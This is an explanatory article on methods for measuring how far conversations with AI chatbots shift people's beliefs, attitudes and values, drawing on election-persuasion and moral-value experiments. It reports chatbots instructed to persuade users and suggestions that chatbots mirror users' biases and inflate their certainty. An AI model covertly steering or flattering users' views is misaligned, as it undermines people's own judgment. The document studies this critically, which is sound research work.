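# Measuring how much an AI adviser shifts a person's views

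## What does it mean for an adviser to shift someone's views?

Research on adviser influence measures how much a conversation with an AI system changes what a person believes, favours or values. The advisers are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text how to reply to users. About half of American adults report using chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Some also ask for advice on political, moral and personal questions. Researchers study the effects of this advice with methods from psychology and statistics, mainly experiments that randomly assign who receives it.

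The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) reported that Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Democrat in Corona, California, used Claude to help him vote. He uploaded his ballot, which listed 61 candidates for governor, and asked which of them best matched his values. He narrowed the field to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, and asked Claude how to think strategically about the choice. He picked Becerra and filled out the whole ballot in less than half an hour. He called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done."

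Siebelink began undecided and ended with a candidate, but this does not show that Claude caused the change, because he had a ballot to fill in and was going to decide somehow. Without Claude, he might have read a voter guide and picked Becerra anyway, talked to a neighbour and picked Steyer, or left the line blank. How much Claude influenced him depends on which of these would have happened, and neither the transcript nor his satisfaction with the conversation can show that.

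### Beliefs, attitudes, values and behaviour

"Views" covers several things that can change independently. A belief is what a person takes to be true, and researchers often ask people to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes a particular thing, such as a policy or a candidate. A value is a goal or standard that a person applies across many situations. Behaviour is what a person does, such as voting or giving money.

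Mia Taylor, another voter in the Inquirer's story, shows why the distinction matters. Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. If Taylor took that advice, her behaviour would have changed because of a new belief about which vote was more likely to stop Pratt. She might not have liked Bass any better, and her values could have stayed the same. Someone who saw only her ballot could not tell which of these had changed.

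Values are the hardest of the four to observe. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) distinguishes ten basic values, including security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. He holds that values apply across situations, while attitudes usually concern particular ones. In his account, people also rank their values, and the trade-off between competing values guides their attitudes. So a person's values can change without the person acquiring a new one, for example if benevolence becomes more important to them than achievement. A single attitude is also weak evidence of a person's values. A driver who comes to support a congestion charge may have learned that it shortens journeys, or may now care more about other people's air than about driving where she likes. She would give the same answer about the charge in both cases, but only the change in values should also affect her answers on quite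 different subjects.

An adviser can also change how sure people are of their views. Zakary Tormala, a psychologist, described attitude certainty to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) as a subjective sense of confidence or conviction about an opinion. Someone might rate a policy 7 out of 10 both before and after a conversation but go from "not very sure" to "completely sure" of that rating. Researchers who recorded only the ratings would report no influence, but the change matters because people usually defend the attitudes they are sure of more firmly and act on them more. However, *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, which does not always make the attitude stronger. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, suspects that chatbots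 make voters more certain by selecting material that supports the views they already lean toward. "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world," he told NPR. Researchers can test this conjecture only if they ask about certainty separately.

A belief is often measured with one number that reflects both which side a person is on and how sure they are. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who moves from 60 to 90 on "the charge will cut traffic" has become surer without changing sides. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 has changed sides but is no surer than before. Most people would call the second move the bigger change of mind, though it is smaller on the scale.

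### The view the person would have held anyway

The usual definition of influence comes from statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out a model, which he credits mainly to Donald Rubin, in which every person has two potential responses. Write Y_t(u) for the response that person u would give after a treatment t, here the advice, and Y_c(u) for the response that the same person would give after some alternative c. The effect of the advice on that person is the difference:

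Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

An adviser's influence is the view a person holds after the advice minus the view they would have held at that moment without it. The view they would have held without the advice is called the counterfactual baseline. It can differ from the view they held before the conversation, though the two are easy to confuse. If a week of bad news would have lowered someone's support for a policy from 50 to 40, and talking to a chatbot kept it at 50, then the chatbot had an effect of +10 even though the person's answer didn't change.

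Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Claude may have had a large effect on Siebelink's views compared with no help, but none compared with a good voter guide. An effect therefore means little unless we know the alternative, and choosing the alternative is itself a substantial problem.

Nobody can observe both responses in the same person, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Siebelink either consulted Claude before that vote or he did not. The problem is minor for some objects, such as the light switch in Holland's example. One can flick it on, flick it off and compare, provided that the room behaves the same way from one minute to the next and the first flick doesn't affect the second. People meet neither condition, because their opinions drift and a voter who has read a case for Becerra cannot go back to not having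 read it.

### What random assignment recovers

One solution is to estimate the average shift across a group instead of each individual's shift. As an example, the table shows how strongly four invented residents of a city support a proposed congestion charge, on a scale from 0 to 100, in both possible worlds. A real researcher could not observe both for the same person.

| Resident | Without advice | With advice | Effect |
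|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Omar | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Lena | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Piet | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Average | 50 | 55 | +5 |

The true average effect is 5 points. Suppose the residents now choose for themselves whether to ask a chatbot about the charge, and only Lena and Piet, who already like it, do so. A researcher sees an average of 75 among those who asked and 30 among those who did not, a gap of 45 points. Only 5 of those points come from the advice. The other 40 are the gap that would have existed between the two pairs anyway (70 against 30). Simply comparing people who use AI advisers with people who do not can therefore misstate the effect of the advice, and studying more people of each kind does not fix this.

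Suppose instead that the researcher draws two of the four names from a hat. There are six possible pairs, all equally likely, and the gap between the two groups is −35, −7.5, +2.5, +7.5, +17.5 or +45, depending on the draw. The average of those six numbers is 5. Random assignment works because the draw does not depend on what anyone thinks of the charge, so neither group starts with a systematic advantage. The people who do not get the adviser are in the comparison condition, and their average is used to estimate the counterfactual baseline of those who do.

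The estimate from any single draw of four people can still be very wrong, like the −35. With a thousand people in each group, lopsided draws become very rare.

The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome caused by random assignment to the adviser. The average covers everyone assigned to the adviser, including people who type two words and leave. A researcher who drops those people from the analysis is back to comparing people who chose to engage with people who had no such choice.

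An average also hides differences between people. Piet moved against the charge while Lena moved towards it, and the average of +5 describes neither of them. Had the four effects been +20, +20, −20 and −20, the average would have been zero even though everyone had moved. Holland argues that where effects vary widely between people, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest. Researchers can split the sample, by party for example, and estimate an average for each part, but an average for a smaller group still doesn't show the effect on Siebelink.

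### Units and uncertainty

Suppose 2,000 residents take part, half of them with the adviser, and average support is 55 with the adviser and 50 without. The treatment effect is 5 points. The adviser may have moved everyone by 5 points, or one person in ten by 50, so the effect does not mean that 5 percent of people changed sides.

It is also unclear whether 5 points is a lot, and another team may have used a scale from 1 to 7. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers between people. If residents' ratings have an SD of 25 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. A shift of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 is also 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the advised group would be at about the 58th percentile of the comparison group. This is a modest shift, and the two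 groups still overlap almost entirely.

The SD is a convenient unit, but it can mislead because it depends on who took part. Among residents who mostly agree with one another, with an SD of 15, the same 5 points would count as 0.33 SD. It therefore helps to check the raw points too.

The random draw makes every estimate uncertain, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain. In the example, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 points, or 0.11 to 0.29 SD. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true average effect. With 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, the interval would run from roughly −2 to 12, so the advice could have had no effect or more than twice the estimated effect.

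The interval is reliable only if the researchers did not search through many outcomes for a significant result. A team that measures twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the adviser affects, has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference at the conventional 5 percent threshold. To guard against this, a team can preregister its study by filing a dated public plan before collecting data. The plan fixes the main outcome, the sample size and the analysis. The team can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which findings came from the planned analysis.

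### Why people want the measurement

Elections are the most immediate reason to measure these shifts. Just before the American midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots had been getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A shift too small for any voter to notice can decide a close race if it consistently favors one side. But David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the systems tend to mirror their users' biases. In that case, shifts to the left and right could cancel out in the average while both sides grew surer of their views.

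Laws and company promises are also reasons to measure these shifts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which targets harmful manipulation, and a 2025 American executive order against "woke AI". Anthropic says that Claude's answers should help people reach their own conclusions and should not steer them toward a viewpoint, and OpenAI says that it monitors its models for political bias. Reading the answers is one way to check such promises, but an answer that looks balanced may still shift readers' views, and only a measurement on people can show whether it does.

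The goal is not for an adviser to have zero influence. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, argue that rewarding models for leaving views unchanged might lead them to keep users from changing their minds even when users want to. A treatment effect measures how much views changed, but not whether the change was legitimate.

The last worry is that one adviser can push many people the same way. If 10,000 people each consult a different friend, and the friends push in random directions with an SD of 10 points, the pushes nearly cancel, and the average opinion typically moves by about a tenth of a point. If all 10,000 consult the same adviser and it pushes everyone by 3 points, the average moves by 3. Using several advisers helps only if they push differently, and Hewitt and colleagues detected no significant overall difference between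 six leading models in how they shifted people's views on policy. They found this encouraging because the shifts tended to go the same way as those of citizens who had deliberated together. But if the models all pushed people in a bad direction, switching to another company's chatbot would offer little protection.

Their experiment measured attitudes to policies. Pushing many people's values in the same direction would affect their views on more questions, because a person who has come to rank independence above tradition also applies that ranking to questions the adviser never discussed. The effect would also be harder to detect. A randomized experiment needs a comparison group whose views show what people would think without the adviser, and once most of a society has been thinking with the same few systems for years, those systems will already have shifted the comparison group's views.

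## Why are before-and-after ratings not enough?

The simplest way to measure an adviser's influence is to ask people what they think, let them talk to the adviser, and ask them again. But answers also change for other reasons. People read the question differently the second time, or hesitate between the same two numbers and pick the other one. The difference between the ratings includes these changes as well as the adviser's effect. Researchers therefore combine the two ratings with random assignment.

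### The standard experiment

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), used this design during three national elections. In the American version, participants first rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also rated how likely they were to vote, and wrote a few lines about the policy issue or personal trait that mattered most to them. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue for either Harris or Trump. The chatbot received the person's ratings and written answers. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the candidates again on the same scale. The researchers compared the two groups' second ratings, adjusting for the first.

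Before the conversation, the researchers described the AI as neutral and non-judgmental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which does not fit this procedure.

Of the 2,457 Americans who completed the first set of questions, 2,306 finished the experiment. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the chatbots. If many Harris supporters had quit talking to the Trump chatbot, for example, the remaining groups would no longer have been comparable. The table shows how much the two groups' views differed after the conversations in each country.

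| Election | Participants | Gap between the two chatbots (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 (Harris, Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada, 2025 (Carney, Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland, 2025 (Trzaskowski, Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The Canadian and Polish gaps are for chatbots that were free to use facts. Other participants in those countries talked to chatbots instructed to avoid facts and evidence, and the gap among them was only about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland.

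Nobody in these three experiments talked to a neutral chatbot, so each figure is the difference between the effects of two opposing advisers. In Canada, people who met the fact-using Carney chatbot moved 4.6 points toward Carney, and people who met the Poilievre chatbot moved 5.2 points toward Poilievre. These changes don't establish that each chatbot moved people by about 5 points, because answering a second time could also have shifted the ratings. If it moved everyone 1 point toward Carney, the Carney chatbot's own effect would be 3.6 points and the Poilievre chatbot's 6.2, but the gap between the groups would still be 9.8 points. Because people were randomly assigned, we can attribute that gap to the chatbots, but we can't tell how much each one contributed.

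What the researchers randomize also matters. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants gave a first rating, talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view, and gave a second rating. The researchers randomized only whether participants saw a warning beforehand. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the effect of the warning but not the effect of the conversation, because everyone talked to the chatbot.

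### What the first rating adds

Lin and colleagues assigned participants at random, so they could have ignored the first ratings and compared only the second ones. The estimate would still have been right on average, but much less precise, because Americans differ widely in what they think of Donald Trump before they talk to a chatbot.

With n people in each group and an SD of σ, the variance of the difference between the two group averages is 2σ²/n. Adjusting for the first rating removes the part of the spread that the first rating predicts. If r is the correlation between the two ratings, the variance becomes:

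2σ²(1 − r²)/n

Suppose r = 0.8. Then 1 − r² = 0.36, so the variance falls to 36 percent of what it was. The width of the confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so it falls to 60 percent. In the invented experiment on the congestion charge, with 2,000 residents and an effect of 5 points, the adjustment would narrow the interval from 2.8–7.2 to 3.7–6.3. Without a first rating, the researcher would need about 5,600 residents to get the same precision.

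Some researchers subtract the first rating from the second and compare the average changes. If the ratings are equally spread out at both times, this multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r), which is 0.4 when r = 0.8, nearly as good as adjusting by regression. But when r is below 0.5, subtracting is worse than ignoring the first rating, because it adds more noise than it removes. Regression adjustment does not have this problem.

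In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues' model explained 93.8 percent of the variance in second ratings, and nearly all of that came from the first rating. Because only 6.2 percent was left unexplained, the estimate was about as precise as one from an unadjusted experiment with 37,000 people. Without the first rating, the interval around the 2.9-point effect would have run from roughly −0.6 to 6.3, and the team could not have ruled out that the two chatbots had the same effect. In Canada and Poland, the models explained about 79 percent of the variance, which still gave the precision of an unadjusted experiment with almost five times as many participants.

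The adjustment also corrects for chance differences between groups in their first ratings. The two American groups differed by about 2 points, which is two thirds of the size of the effect, and an unadjusted comparison would have included that difference in the result.

Survey researchers have traditionally worried that asking the same question twice changes the answer. People might stick to their first rating to look consistent, or guess what the study is about and give the answers the researchers seem to want (a demand effect). Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without a first rating in six studies and found that including one greatly improved precision and caused little or no bias. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this was thin support for a change in practice, since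 all six studies used convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers. A larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, used six classic experiments and 13,163 American adults and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

### Change without a direction

When an adviser moves people in opposite directions, the changes cancel in the average. Averaging the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, prevents this but counts noise as influence.

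If the same residents, with an SD of 25 points and r = 0.8, give both ratings without an adviser, their average rating stays the same but individual ratings still change. The changes have an SD of 25 × √(2 × 0.2) = 15.8 points. If they follow a bell curve, the average unsigned change is about 12.6 points, even though no adviser influenced anyone. An adviser that raises everyone's rating by exactly 5 points would increase that average to 13.2. A researcher without a comparison condition would therefore report 13 points of influence instead of the true 5, and a researcher who compared the unsigned changes of the two groups would find a difference of only 0.6 points.

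Counts of people who switched sides have a similar weakness. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) compared people's stances before and after they read an AI system's response. In 21.0 percent of cases, people switched to the AI's opposing stance, and in 22.1 percent their belief did not change. Someone who is nearly undecided might switch sides when asked again, even without reading anything, so the AI may not have caused all of the switches.

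A better measure counts a change as positive if the person moved toward the position the adviser argued for and negative if they moved away. Noise then tends to cancel out. But this works only if the direction the adviser argues in is unrelated to the person's first rating.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose the residents' average support for the charge is 50, and consider everyone who answered 90. Nobody tries to persuade them. If the average and the spread stay the same over time and the two ratings have a straight-line relation, then:

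expected second rating = mean + r × (first rating − mean)

With r = 0.8, this gives 50 + 0.8 × (90 − 50) = 82. The group's average falls by 8 points although nothing has happened to the group. The average for residents who first answered 20 rises to 26.

This is regression to the mean. A rating of 90 reflects partly a settled view and partly chance. More residents have a settled view of around 85 than of around 95, so most people who answer 90 have rated a bit above their settled view, and that chance error does not carry over to their next rating. Opinion in the city does not become more moderate, because other residents' ratings move away from the middle by chance and the overall spread stays the same. The formula also works backwards, so people whose second rating is 90 had an average first rating of 82.

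Any study that selects people by their first rating has this problem. *Just the Facts* (2026), a paper on how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, includes an analysis of only those people who first rated their belief at 50 or higher. Their average rating would probably fall somewhat even without a conversation. Ratings in a control group that started at similar levels would fall too, so comparing the two groups helps show how much of the drop came from the conversation.

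In the Canadian election experiment, the Carney chatbot had instructions to make Carney's own supporters more likely to vote. Among supporters who had put their chance of voting below 100 percent, the rating rose by 5.4 points. Among those who had already answered 100, it fell by 1.2. The encouragement is unlikely to have discouraged these keenest voters, whose ratings could only stay at 100 or go down. Lin and colleagues explain a similar fall in Poland as regression to the mean, which probably also explains some of the 5.4-point rise. When the researchers compared Carney supporters who talked to the fact-using Carney chatbot with those who talked to its Poilievre counterpart, the estimated effect on turnout was 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.7. Some of the rise may still be real, since the effect looked larger among supporters with lower first ratings, though this difference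 fell just short of significance.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The Nature Asia release also reports that the chatbots moved opponents more than they strengthened supporters. Either persuasion or regression to the mean could produce this pattern. Regression moves Trump voters toward Harris whichever chatbot they talk to. American ratings were very stable, so this drift is small, but for someone one SD from the average, the formula puts it at a little over a point, more than a quarter of the reported shift.

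Comparing Trump voters who met the Harris chatbot with Trump voters who met the Trump chatbot removes this drift, because both groups drift alike. The model in the supplement implies a gap of about 3.7 points for a person one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average, and about 2.1 for a person one standard deviation to the Harris side. The chatbots therefore shifted preferences on both sides, but the 3.9 points cannot all be attributed to the Harris chatbot.

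### A chatbot that argued toward the middle

Regression to the mean is harder to remove in Teng, Zhong and colleagues' experiment (*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 2026) because the chatbot's instructions depended on the first rating.

Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same scenario again. In four of the rounds the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating. In the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios once more. (Whether such ratings measure values or opinions about eight cases is a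 separate matter.)

If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness. If it was exactly 5, the direction was random. So unless the rating was 5, the chatbot pushed it in the direction it was likely to move anyway. The table gives the average ratings of the 26 participants who saw both kinds of argument and returned for the follow-up.

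| Conversation | First rating | Second rating | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The bottom row could be flat even if people's ratings changed, because it averages scenarios that they first rated high with scenarios that they first rated low. If the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the changes could cancel out.

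The formula shows how much of the shift could be regression to the mean. Suppose the mean is 5.4 and r = 0.8. A first rating of 7.49 then leads to an expected second rating of 7.07, close to the 7.10 that Teng and colleagues observed. A first rating of 3.19 leads to an expected 3.63, compared with the observed 4.44. Regression would then explain the entire shift toward leniency and about a third of the shift toward strictness. The real r over five minutes is probably higher than 0.8, since people remember what they just answered, but it can't be calculated from the averages in the table.

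The study's main measure, a "persuasion index", has the same weakness. Teng and colleagues calculated it by dividing the change in a rating by the first rating. After the moral conversations, they counted a change as positive if it went the way the chatbot argued. The neutral chats had no such direction, so they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative. A fall from 8 to 7 therefore scored +0.125 after a moral conversation in which the chatbot argued for a lower rating, and −0.125 after a neutral chat. Regression to the mean raises the index in the moral condition, where movement toward the middle always counts as success, but partly cancels out in the control condition. The index was 0.087 in the moral condition and −0.020 in the control condition straight after the conversations, and 0.158 and 0.030 at follow-up, after the team removed two outliers. Both differences were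 statistically significant, but neither separates persuasion from regression to the mean.

Dividing the change by the first rating adds another distortion, because a rise from 2 to 3 counts four times as much as a fall from 8 to 7. This may be why the control group's index was slightly positive at follow-up even though its average rating had gone down.

Teng and colleagues did address regression to the mean in their supplement, with the right kind of comparison. They split the control scenarios by whether the first rating was above or below 5, and compared each group with the persuaded ratings that started on the same side. Straight after the conversations, the persuaded ratings had moved in both directions, while the matched controls had not moved significantly. The difference between the two was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045). This is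 reasonable evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect, though from a small sample.

The evidence is weaker for the claim about the following two weeks. The abstract reports that the effect grew, because the total change since the first rating was larger at follow-up than straight after the conversation. But the ratings did not change significantly between those two points. In the supplement, ratings of control scenarios that started high fell significantly over the two weeks (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same.

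Teng and colleagues read this as a sign that persuasion lasted. But the effect is the gap between the persuaded ratings and the controls, and that gap shrinks if the persuaded ratings stay the same while the controls fall toward them. As a hypothetical example, if the high controls went from 7.4 straight after the chat to 7.1 at follow-up, while the persuaded ratings were 7.0 both times, the effect would have shrunk from 0.4 points to 0.1. The supplement gives no averages for the split controls, so the real remaining effect is unknown and could still be substantial. The comparison does not support growth in the effect, at least for leniency.

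The evidence on strictness is less clear. Low controls rose a little over the two weeks, as expected from regression to the mean, but the difference from the persuaded ratings was not significant (p = 0.120). The supplement also describes the persuaded ratings as decreasing further, but in the main results they rose from 4.44 to 4.67.

The study could have avoided most of this problem simply by having the chatbot choose its direction at random for every scenario, as it did for ratings of exactly 5. The chatbot would then have argued for strictness after half of the high ratings, and regression to the mean would have moved ratings away from the chatbot's position as often as toward it.

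Researchers who want to argue against people's existing views can randomize within each starting group. Lin and colleagues did this in a further experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Strong opponents, with first ratings below 20, talked to either a chatbot that argued for the measure or a control chatbot. Strong supporters, above 80, talked to either a chatbot that argued against it or a control. Compared with the control, the persuasive chatbot raised opponents' support by 14.8 points (interval 6.0 to 23.7, 99 people) and lowered supporters' by 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9, 209 people). According to the fitted model, an opponent who started at 0 would end at 6.7 after the control conversation. A before-and-after comparison would have counted those 6.7 points as part of the persuasive chatbot's effect.

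### The choice of outcome

A well-designed experiment can still miss an effect if it measures the wrong thing. In the published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee for the American election study argued that a committed supporter who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and that it would be more useful to know how many people crossed 50. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, and at least some of the movement showed up in their answers. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the Harris chatbot than after the Trump chatbot, and the share choosing Trump was 2.2 points lower.

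Studies can also measure how certain people are of their views. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had people talk with GPT-4 for three rounds about a political issue such as housing or immigration. They randomly assigned the chatbot to try to strengthen the person's view, try to weaken it, or have a neutral conversation, and measured how confident people were in their belief. The preprint on the experiment, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, reports 1,968 participants. It found that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points on average when the chatbot tried to weaken it, but did not rise when the chatbot tried to strengthen it. The later conference abstract, which counts the 1,293 people who took part in both waves, makes a weaker claim, that GPT-4 lowered confidence more reliably than it raised it.

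Sevi and Mekik could have missed most of the change in people's views if they had recorded only which side people were on. *Artificial Influence?* measured both side and certainty among 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Conversations with ChatGPT lowered their certainty, and 29 percent switched to the accurate version of the belief.

The reason confidence did not rise is less clear. Doubt may be easier to plant than to remove, but the scale may also have hidden some increases. Someone who starts at 100 can report becoming less confident but not more. The American election experiment shows this ceiling effect. Among Trump supporters who had put their chance of voting below 100 percent, the Trump chatbot raised it by 4.0 points compared with the Harris chatbot. Among those who had already answered 100, the difference was 0.8 points. Random assignment does not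 solve the problem, because the limit affects the persuaded group and not the control group. Solving it requires a better scale, which *Confronting core issues* tried to build when it tested whether opposing arguments make people's attitudes more extreme.

Evidence from other settings suggests that AI can also make people more certain. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* found that people held their beliefs more strongly after reading the AI's response in a fact-checking task. The researchers suggest that verifiable evidence gives people a firm basis for their beliefs, whether it confirms or overturns their first view. Political issues like housing and immigration rarely offer that, so the asymmetry that Sevi and Mekik found may not extend to questions with a checkable answer.

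## Which alternative should the adviser be compared with?

A comparison group lets researchers separate an adviser's influence from noise and regression to the mean, but they still have to decide what people in that group do. Its members could do nothing, read a leaflet, search the web or talk to a different chatbot. The same adviser can show a large effect when compared with one of these alternatives and no effect when compared with another, even if the researchers make no mistakes.

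The right alternative depends on the decision at hand. A voter choosing between Claude and a printed voter guide needs to know how the two differ. A company that worries about a slant in its new model should compare it with the old one. A government that wants to know how much AI has influenced an election needs to know what voters would have thought with no AI, which is much harder to find out.

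### One adviser, eight answers

Suppose researchers randomly assign 9,000 residents to nine groups of 1,000. One group talks to a chatbot that favours the congestion charge, and its average support afterwards is 58 out of 100. The table shows invented averages for the other eight groups and ignores sampling error to keep the arithmetic simple.

| What the comparison group does | Average support | Adviser's effect | What the effect includes |
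|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | +8 | Everything about the conversation |
| Chats with the same model about pets | 50 | +8 | Everything specific to the charge |
| Writes down its own thoughts on the charge | 52 | +6 | Information, conversation and slant |
| Reads the adviser's arguments on a page | 56 | +2 | Conversation |
| Searches the web | 58 | 0 | Differences between the adviser and the search results |
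| Talks to a human who favours the charge | 57 | +1 | Differences between the adviser and that human |
| Talks to the same model, told to be even-handed | 55 | +3 | Slant |
| Talks to the same model, told to oppose the charge | 44 | +14 | The gap between two opposite slants |

When the SD is 25 points, the adviser's effect is 0.32 SD compared with nothing, 0.08 SD compared with a page of text, and zero compared with a web search.

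A chat on an unrelated topic, like the one about dogs and cats in Teng and colleagues' experiment, takes the same time and puts people in the same situation. Comparing the adviser with such a chat removes any effect of simply using a chatbot, such as a better mood. Comparing it with private reflection removes the effect of thinking about the subject, since people sometimes change their minds when they have to spell out their reasons, even if they learn nothing new. That effect accounts for 2 of the 8 points in the table.

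The page of text gives people the adviser's facts and arguments but can't answer questions or adapt to the reader. Experiments on values and on conspiracy beliefs use written material for a similar purpose. Because the page has the same slant as the adviser, we can't learn from this comparison whether the facts or the slant moved people. To find out, we need to compare the adviser with the even-handed version of the chatbot.

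The 8 points can be divided into 2 for thinking, 4 for the arguments and 2 for the conversation. These figures must add up to 8 because each is the difference between neighbouring groups, but they may not measure separate effects. If facts persuade people more in conversation than on paper, some of the 2 points assigned to conversation come from the facts and the conversation together.

The adviser may have influenced people even though the difference between it and web search was zero, because both groups ended up 8 points above the people who did nothing. Perhaps the evidence favours the charge and people find it either way, or perhaps the chatbot and the search results lean in the same direction.

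### Chatbots against search engines

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 UK residents rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. Each person then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated all the statements again. The two topics each person had not researched served as a no-contact comparison.

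People came to believe true statements more and false ones less on the topics they researched than on those they left alone, with an estimated effect of 0.26 (95 percent interval 0.19 to 0.32). The difference between chatbots and search engines was only 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13). Research also moved people toward progressive statements and away from conservative ones, by 0.23, and chatbots again differed from search by 0.02. A team that compared chatbots only with the unresearched topics could have concluded that chatbots make people more progressive, even though a comparison with search would have shown no political effect.

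The case for equality is a little weak. Luettgau and colleagues set in advance a range of differences too small to matter, and they report that their interval encloses it. To establish equivalence, the interval would have to lie inside the range, because a wider interval includes differences large enough to matter. If the true difference were at the top of the interval, 0.13, the chatbots' advantage would be half as large as the effect of doing research.

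In a further trial with 1,711 people, the team compared standard GPT-4o with versions told to be persuasive or to support the user's existing beliefs. They found no difference in how well people came to separate true statements from false ones (0.03, from −0.06 to 0.12). But the persuasive version took a side at random, so this figure could have been close to zero even if the chatbot had persuaded people equally well in both directions.

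Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also found that the effect depended on the comparison. In two experiments on American crime rates and vaccine safety, ChatGPT users learned more than people who had no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

### Written arguments and human persuaders

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether conversation adds anything to the arguments themselves. The participants were Americans who chose any point except the midpoint on a seven-point scale about whether the country should admit fewer immigrants each year. One group talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to move them toward the midpoint. A second group read the same list of arguments. The third talked to a participant from the opposite side of the scale, who had the same arguments and would earn a dollar for changing their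 partner's opinion.

Afterwards the groups, of about 280 people each, did not differ significantly in their distance from the midpoint. People enjoyed the chatbot most and felt that it addressed their concerns best. It also covered more arguments than the human persuaders, with a median of five per conversation compared with three. These advantages had no detectable effect on opinions. If anything, the page did slightly better. After Walter adjusted for first ratings and other differences, both chat groups were about 0.13 points further from the midpoint than the page group, a marginally significant difference.

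So conversation added little or nothing to the arguments here, but we can't tell from the trial how much the arguments themselves changed people's views, because every group received them. Walter reports that people moved toward the midpoint in all three groups, and that the shift was statistically significant for the chatbot and the page. Regression to the mean would have pulled people toward the midpoint anyway, because he had excluded everyone who started there. Even the human persuaders moved 0.12 points toward it, not significantly less than the people they were trying to persuade. But the persuaders had read the arguments too, so regression may not be the whole explanation.

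The result for humans also depends on which humans do the persuading. Walter's persuaders were ordinary survey participants with a dollar at stake, and a trained canvasser or a close friend might do better. It is also hard to keep other differences out of the comparison. The recruitment platform required Walter to tell people in advance that they would talk to another person, and this group felt differently about its opponents before the conversations began. Fortunately for the main result, its opinions on immigration had not changed.

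### Chatbots that are meant to be neutral

To isolate the effect of an adviser's slant, researchers need to compare it with a chatbot that has none. In an earlier experiment on American support for Ukraine, with 811 people, Walter compared a persuader that argued for the midpoint with a chatbot he called neutral. He wanted both groups to discuss the war so that he could separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of thinking about the subject. But he instructed the neutral chatbot to confirm each person's existing view, supply facts that supported it and avoid anything that might raise doubts.

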